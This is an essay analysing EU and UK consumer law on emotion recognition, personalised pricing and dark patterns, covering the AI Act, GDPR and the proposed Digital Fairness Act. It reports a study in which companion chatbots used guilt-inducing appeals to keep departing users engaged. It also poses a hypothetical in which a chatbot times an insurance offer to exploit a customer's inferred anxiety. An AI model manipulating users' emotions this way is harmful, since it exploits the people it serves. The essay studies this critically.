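In an earlier article, *Nothing to Be Happy about* (2021), Durovic and Jonathon Watson discuss systems that infer how a customer feels, such as call centres that use voice analysis to pass angry callers to a human, and cars that respond to a driver's tiredness. They accept that such systems can be useful and that their accuracy is in doubt. They worry about a seller that detects sadness and encourages "retail therapy".

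Durovic and Watson argue that EU law describes emotions as highly sensitive but does not protect them accordingly. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which do not include emotions. Biometric data qualify only when a company uses them to identify someone, so a camera that reads a shopper's mood without identifying her falls outside that category. Treating emotions as health data might help, but Durovic and Watson think this could stretch the category too far. Sears and Zard (2023) also find that the GDPR does not explicitly classify emotion data as special.

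Durovic and Watson then examined the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The draft would have banned some manipulative systems, but only if they were used "in order to" distort behaviour, which implied intent, and caused physical or psychological harm. It left economic harm to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It also defined emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so a company could use other data to recognise emotions without having to tell people. Its list of vulnerabilities did not include temporary states of mind.

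The final Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of these criticisms. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which can include harm to financial interests, according to the Act's recitals. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but still not those due to a passing mood.

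The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. HKS Student Policy Review's *George Orwell's Dystopian World Is Coming to Life* concludes that using it for marketing appears to be lawful under the Act, though other EU laws still apply. Companies that use it must tell the people exposed to it, and further duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027. The Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, so these rules don't cover a system that infers emotion only from typed words. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that there is no sound scientific evidence for emotion recognition.

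However, a chatbot may not need to read emotions accurately to influence people. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots say when a user tries to leave. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, some chatbots replied to a goodbye with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. These appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and were also more likely to say they would give up the app. The experiments measured attention, not spending, but they show that a well-timed message can change what consumers do.

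### A chatbot that times its offer

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot three times in five minutes, late at night, whether she could cancel her trip. The system infers from her words that she is anxious and immediately offers her cancellation insurance for €39 with the message "Cover yourself now and stop worrying." The price and terms are accurate, and she can click "No thanks". Calm customers see the same offer at checkout, next to a cheaper policy.

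No entry on the blacklist covers timing an offer to match someone's mood. If a company's chatbot made such an offer and falsely said the price would last only ten minutes, the company would break the rule against false claims of limited availability. A regulator could require the company to provide evidence for the time limit.

Article 6 probably doesn't apply to the accurate version. It would apply if the policy excluded the problem she had asked about, because "stop worrying" would then mislead her about the product's benefits. The conversation and the policy would be enough to prove this.

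Under Article 7, she could argue that the company should have told her it was using her mood to time the offer. Durovic and Watson suggest that when a product includes emotion recognition, information about that feature may be material. She would have to extend this argument to emotion recognition used as a sales method. She would also have to show that the average consumer needs the information and would probably make a different decision if they had it. Her case would be stronger if the chat looked like neutral customer support, since Article 7 also forbids hiding a commercial purpose.

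The timing counts in her favour under Articles 8 and 9, but a single polite, easily refused offer is unlikely to amount to pressure. Ordinary worry about a trip may not be grave enough for Article 9(c) either. *Targeting on the Basis of Emotions as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (Cartwright, Hyde and Leesakul, 2023) distinguishes between instigating, exacerbating and exploiting an emotion. The chatbot exploited an anxiety that was already there. If it repeated the offer after each refusal and described what she could lose, it would also exacerbate that anxiety, and a finding of undue influence would be much more likely. An internal rule such as "offer insurance when the anxiety score exceeds 0.8" would prove that the company knew what it was exploiting. If the system had learned the tactic itself while maximising sales, the company might have known only that sales were rising.

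The AI Act would add little. The rules on emotion recognition do not apply because the system analyses only her words, and €39 is unlikely to count as significant harm. If she had phoned and the system had analysed her voice, the company would have had to tell her that it was doing so.

That leaves the general clause in Article 5. A court would have to accept that professional diligence rules out using a customer's anxiety in this way, and that the timing appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Because the company aims the early offer at anxious customers, she could ask the court to consider the average member of that group. The best evidence would be a company test in which half of these customers got the offer immediately and half got it the next morning. If 10% of the first group bought the insurance and only 4% of the second, the timing would account for more than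 half of the first group's purchases. Without such records, her only evidence would be her own conversation, and it would be hard to tell from that whether she would have bought the insurance the next morning anyway.

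## What would Durovic change, and how does that compare with current reforms?

The anxious traveller would have a better case if the company had to tell her how it had used her data. In 2019, the EU imposed a similar duty for personalised prices. Durovic and Lech think the reform was an improvement but did not go far enough.

### The 2019 reform

The European Commission's New Deal for Consumers included a directive on digital content and Directive 2019/2161, which created Article 11a.

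Durovic and Lech welcome the package's treatment of services that people get in exchange for their data. Older consumer law defined a sale partly by its price, so it was unclear whether someone who joined a "free" social network had a buyer's rights. The new rules cover contracts in which the consumer provides personal data, unless the trader needs the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. If a photo app that makes money from its users' data doesn't work as promised, the users now have legal remedies against the trader.

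The reform also raised fines. Durovic and Lech give the new maximum as 4% of a trader's annual turnover, or €2 million if the turnover cannot be established. More precisely, each member state's maximum fine must be at least that high in coordinated cross-border cases.

Durovic and Lech see pricing as the weak point. A trader must now tell consumers when it has personalised a price by automated decision-making. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, describes this duty as a way to support informed choices. The duty does not apply when a hotel raises its rates for everyone as rooms sell out. Durovic and Lech object that it "seems to legitimize" price discrimination, because a trader that gives the notice may go on profiling its customers. Their objection is only partly right, since traders were mostly free to set their own prices before 2019 and the reform did not permit anything new. But the notice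 is of little use to consumers, because the trader need not tell them why they got this price or whether other people pay less.

Durovic and Lech also worry about unintended discrimination. In their example, a credit-scoring algorithm associates a postcode with poor credit and so shuts out the residents of a poor area, many of whom belong to a racial minority. They mention that Amazon unintentionally left minority neighbourhoods out of its same-day delivery.

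The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose an online shop sells a lamp for €100 but charges €110 in one postcode area, because customers there rarely compare prices. If 60% of a minority's members live in that area and only 10% of everyone else does, members of the minority pay €106 on average and everyone else pays €101. The algorithm has no data on ethnicity, and a notice that the price is personalised would not reveal the pattern.

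Durovic and Lech doubt that the GDPR would stop this. It restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, but makes exceptions for consent and for information that people have "manifestly made public". Durovic and Lech take the second exception to include a social media profile. It is probably narrower than they suggest, since someone who posts her name and neighbourhood has not obviously published her ethnicity. The GDPR also gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, which an extra €10 for a lamp is unlikely to have.

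Equality law is more promising. The EU already forbids unjustified indirect racial discrimination in the sale of goods and services, so the main difficulty is detecting it. Each customer sees only her own price, and Durovic and Lech stress that opaque algorithms make discrimination hard to prove. They also think it is nearly impossible to remove every stand-in for a protected characteristic from the data beforehand. An authority could instead compare what each group paid, but it would need to know or estimate customers' ethnicity.

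### Combining three fields of law

Durovic and Lech want the EU to coordinate consumer law, data protection law and competition law, which all protect people in markets but by different means. Consumer law corrects unequal bargaining power, data protection law gives people control over their data, and competition law restrains dominant companies and collusion.

Their most concrete suggestion is to add a fairness test to consent. Suppose an exercise app accepts only users who let it sell their location data. Data protection law requires that users agree freely and know what they are agreeing to. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A court applying that fairness test could strike out the app's term even if the user had agreed to it.

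Data protection law and consumer law could also support each other. A breach of data protection law would count towards a finding that the contract is unfair, much as the false interest rate did in *Pereničová*. Consumer law could then determine what happens to the contract, which the GDPR barely addresses. At present the relationship between the two is unclear. For instance, a user who withdraws her consent to data processing may or may not also have withdrawn from the contract. Durovic and Lech would make the GDPR the foundation and have the consumer directives expressly build on it.

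They notice an obstacle but don't resolve it. The 1993 directive does not let courts review the main subject of a contract or whether the price is adequate, as long as the wording is plain. Treating personal data as the price brings the user under consumer law, but it may also exempt the exercise app's central exchange from the fairness test.

Durovic and Lech would go further and extend consumer law to cover the value of what each side gets. This would be a large change, because the law has traditionally not covered whether a consumer got a good deal. It would also be difficult, because, as they concede, one person's data may be impossible to value precisely.

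The combination would help the lamp buyer less. Her complaint is about a price, which the fairness test does not cover, and the shop is unlikely to be dominant enough for competition law to apply.

### The proposals of 2024

In his 2024 article, Durovic moves from data exchange to the screens on which people agree to it. He mainly proposes reforming the directive so that it applies more easily to dark patterns. He also wants the Commission to issue guidance on the digital asymmetry between traders and consumers, and he offers two ideas of his own as subjects for further research.

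One proposal is to show users how much money a company makes from their data, in the hope that a figure in euros would make them compare "free" services. Durovic supports this with a 2011 study of 600,000 American households by the economist Hunt Allcott. Households that regularly received a letter comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours cut their use by 2% on average. An energy price rise of 11% to 20% would have had the same effect.

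The study only weakly supports the proposal. The letters compared people with their neighbours, whereas Durovic would tell them what a company earns. A household can also save money by using slightly less energy, while an app user often has to accept the data terms or leave. Even if the effect carried over, it would be small. For someone who shares data with 50 apps, a 2% reduction means one app fewer. Comparing the result with a price rise makes it sound larger than it is, because households respond little to energy prices.

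Disclosure might even backfire, because a user who learns that an app earns €3 a year from her data may conclude that the data is hardly worth protecting.

Durovic's other idea is to have generative AI simplify privacy policies whenever a site displays them. This would reduce reading time, which he considers one of the main burdens of protecting oneself. He asks who would be responsible if something went wrong. If the trader displays the summary, the directive already answers much of this question, because a summary that misdescribes the policy is a statement by the trader and may be misleading. The question is harder if the summary comes from an independent tool in the user's browser. In either case, the user would still have to accept the terms as written or leave the site.

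### Defaults, choices and the Digital Markets Act

Durovic is more sceptical about other people's solutions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had suggested requiring companies to pre-select the best option for consumers. He replies that consumers differ, so no authority can know what is best for each one. He adds that an authority relying on the average consumer instead would be using a legal construct, and would still have to check that companies had not chosen the default that suited themselves.

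"Smart" defaults would meet the first objection by using data about each user to pre-select the option that suits her. But the company would have to collect and process more data, which would raise the usual problems of consent, and the user could not tell whether the default served her or the company.

The CMA's other suggestion was to pre-select nothing and make people choose. Durovic likes that this gives them an alternative, but points out that a company can still steer their choice through colour, wording or layout.

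Durovic's objection to mandatory defaults is weakest for personalised marketing, the field he cares about most. A default of "share nothing beyond what the service needs" does not require anyone to know a user's tastes, and she can change it if she wants personalised adverts. The GDPR already requires data protection by default. His objection is stronger for purchases such as insurance, where the best option depends on the person.

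Durovic prefers the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU regulation on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. It limits their ability to combine personal data from their main services with data from elsewhere. He reasons that a gatekeeper has less to gain from hiding the location setting if it can't add location data from one service to a profile from another. He calls this the only solution that seems to take account of how people behave, and thinks it may be worth adopting even if people call it paternalistic.

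Durovic describes the rule as a flat ban, but Article 5(2) lets a gatekeeper combine the data if the user consents. The rule therefore still relies on the consent screen, which he calls a façade. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule because Facebook and Instagram users had to either pay for a version without adverts or agree to have their data combined. Meta had not offered them an equivalent service that used less of their data. The rule clearly has force, but it works by requiring better consent, and it does not apply to a fertility app that isn't a gatekeeper.

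### Personalising the protection

Some scholars would use sellers' methods to protect consumers. If a company can predict which customers will overlook a clause, the law could give those customers more protection, based on similar data. Durovic and Poon considered this idea in 2023 for the rules on unfair contract terms, drawing on disputes over the terms of Meta and TikTok.

In one of their examples, TikTok viewers buy virtual gifts for other users, who can convert them into "Diamonds" and then into dollars. TikTok's terms let it set the two conversion rates and cancel the scheme for loosely worded reasons. Personalised law might protect an inexperienced user against such terms but hold an experienced one to them.

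Durovic and Poon instead favour clearer disclosure of terms and stronger standard protections for everyone. They want to preserve a balance between consumer confidence and legal certainty for traders. Their position is convincing for the Diamonds scheme, because TikTok's power to change the rate is equally one-sided for every user, and a court can assess it without profiling any of them. Personalised protection would also require more profiling, which is Durovic's objection to smart defaults. The case for personalised protection is stronger where people's needs differ sharply, as with children, but the law can set protections by age without predicting anyone's behaviour.

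### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and replace it with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the general clause, the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions, so the directive remains the law in December 2026.

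The proposal comes closest to what Durovic wants in its rules on dark patterns. Article 10 would forbid any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that this would fill the gaps in the Digital Services Act's similar ban.

A new part of the blacklist would also prohibit ten designs outright. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. She advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. She argues that such designs spread, even though many were already illegal, because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. The blacklist would ease the problem of proof that Durovic raised, since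 an authority would only have to show that a site used a listed design.

The Commission could add further designs without a new act of Parliament and Council. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including practices in ordinary shops. They also note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, which would settle the argument about endless scrolling.

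On vulnerability, the proposal goes much less far than Durovic does. The new Article 5(3) would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" and add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recently bereaved customer could then qualify, which is doubtful today, but an ordinary user who skims and clicks could not. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks vulnerability comes and goes with money worries, exhaustion or loneliness, and many such moments may not be grave enough to qualify.

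The rules on personalisation are narrower still. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The lamp buyer's postcode doesn't by itself put her in either group, so the shop could go on charging her €110. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also makes the ban less likely to apply to a trader who doesn't check.

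Article 12 would extend to all traders the Digital Services Act's bans on adverts that use profiling of minors or sensitive data. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission had preferred a wider ban in its impact assessment, covering personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the article does not include it.

The dispute over defaults has also resurfaced. Article 17 would largely require companies to provide an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with users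 struggling through inconvenient settings. Durovic's evidence about defaults supports her, even though he doubts mandatory defaults. The Commission did choose a default for children, under which traders would have to switch off virtual currencies until a parent approves them.

Enforcement would change most. The Commission now coordinates large consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports. A parallel proposal would let it investigate such cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Durovic and Lech had asked for stronger coordination between consumer and data protection enforcement, whereas the new power would centralise consumer enforcement. Even so, a regulator with access to a company's records could find patterns that no single customer can see.

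### Consumer groups, business and the missing clause

The day before the plan was published, BEUC backed it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, where its director general called for "clear redlines" against websites that exploit vulnerabilities. In a March checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC had asked the EU to update the core concepts of consumer law, stop misleading and addictive design, and protect consumers against unfair personalisation. The proposal does much of what BEUC asked on design, but less on core concepts and personalisation.

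The cautious side accepts that there are problems but doubts that new rules are always the answer. CERRE had taken this view of the average consumer standard. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) warned that rules for categories of vulnerable people, such as the old or the ill, could overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act and create legal uncertainty. That objection is fair for Article 12, which largely extends existing bans to more traders, but weaker for the ten blacklisted designs, because traders can see plainly what to avoid. Retail associations, in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps and to avoid burdening companies that already comply.

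Durovic calls for guidance on digital asymmetry, but the DSA Observatory (2026), which studies EU platform regulation, proposes a stronger measure in a recent brief. It would write into the law that exploiting digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. Courts could ignore Commission guidance, but they would have to apply a clause in a regulation. Such a clause would settle the hardest legal question in the anxious traveller's case, though she would still have to prove that the timing of the offer had affected her decision.

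### The UK

In April 2025, the consumer rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK's version of the directive. They keep the directive's basic structure, but ban fake reviews and require traders to include compulsory charges in the advertised price. Under the Act, consumers can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. This is closer to Durovic's view than the current EU text is, though the Act does not treat every user as vulnerable.

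The CMA can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025, it opened its first investigations under these powers into eight companies, including the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo. The investigations concerned added fees and sales pressure such as misleading time limits, practices that Durovic discusses as dark patterns. The Act did not copy the EU's duty to disclose personalised prices, so a British lamp buyer who was not told that her postcode raised the price would have to argue that the shop's silence was a misleading omission.
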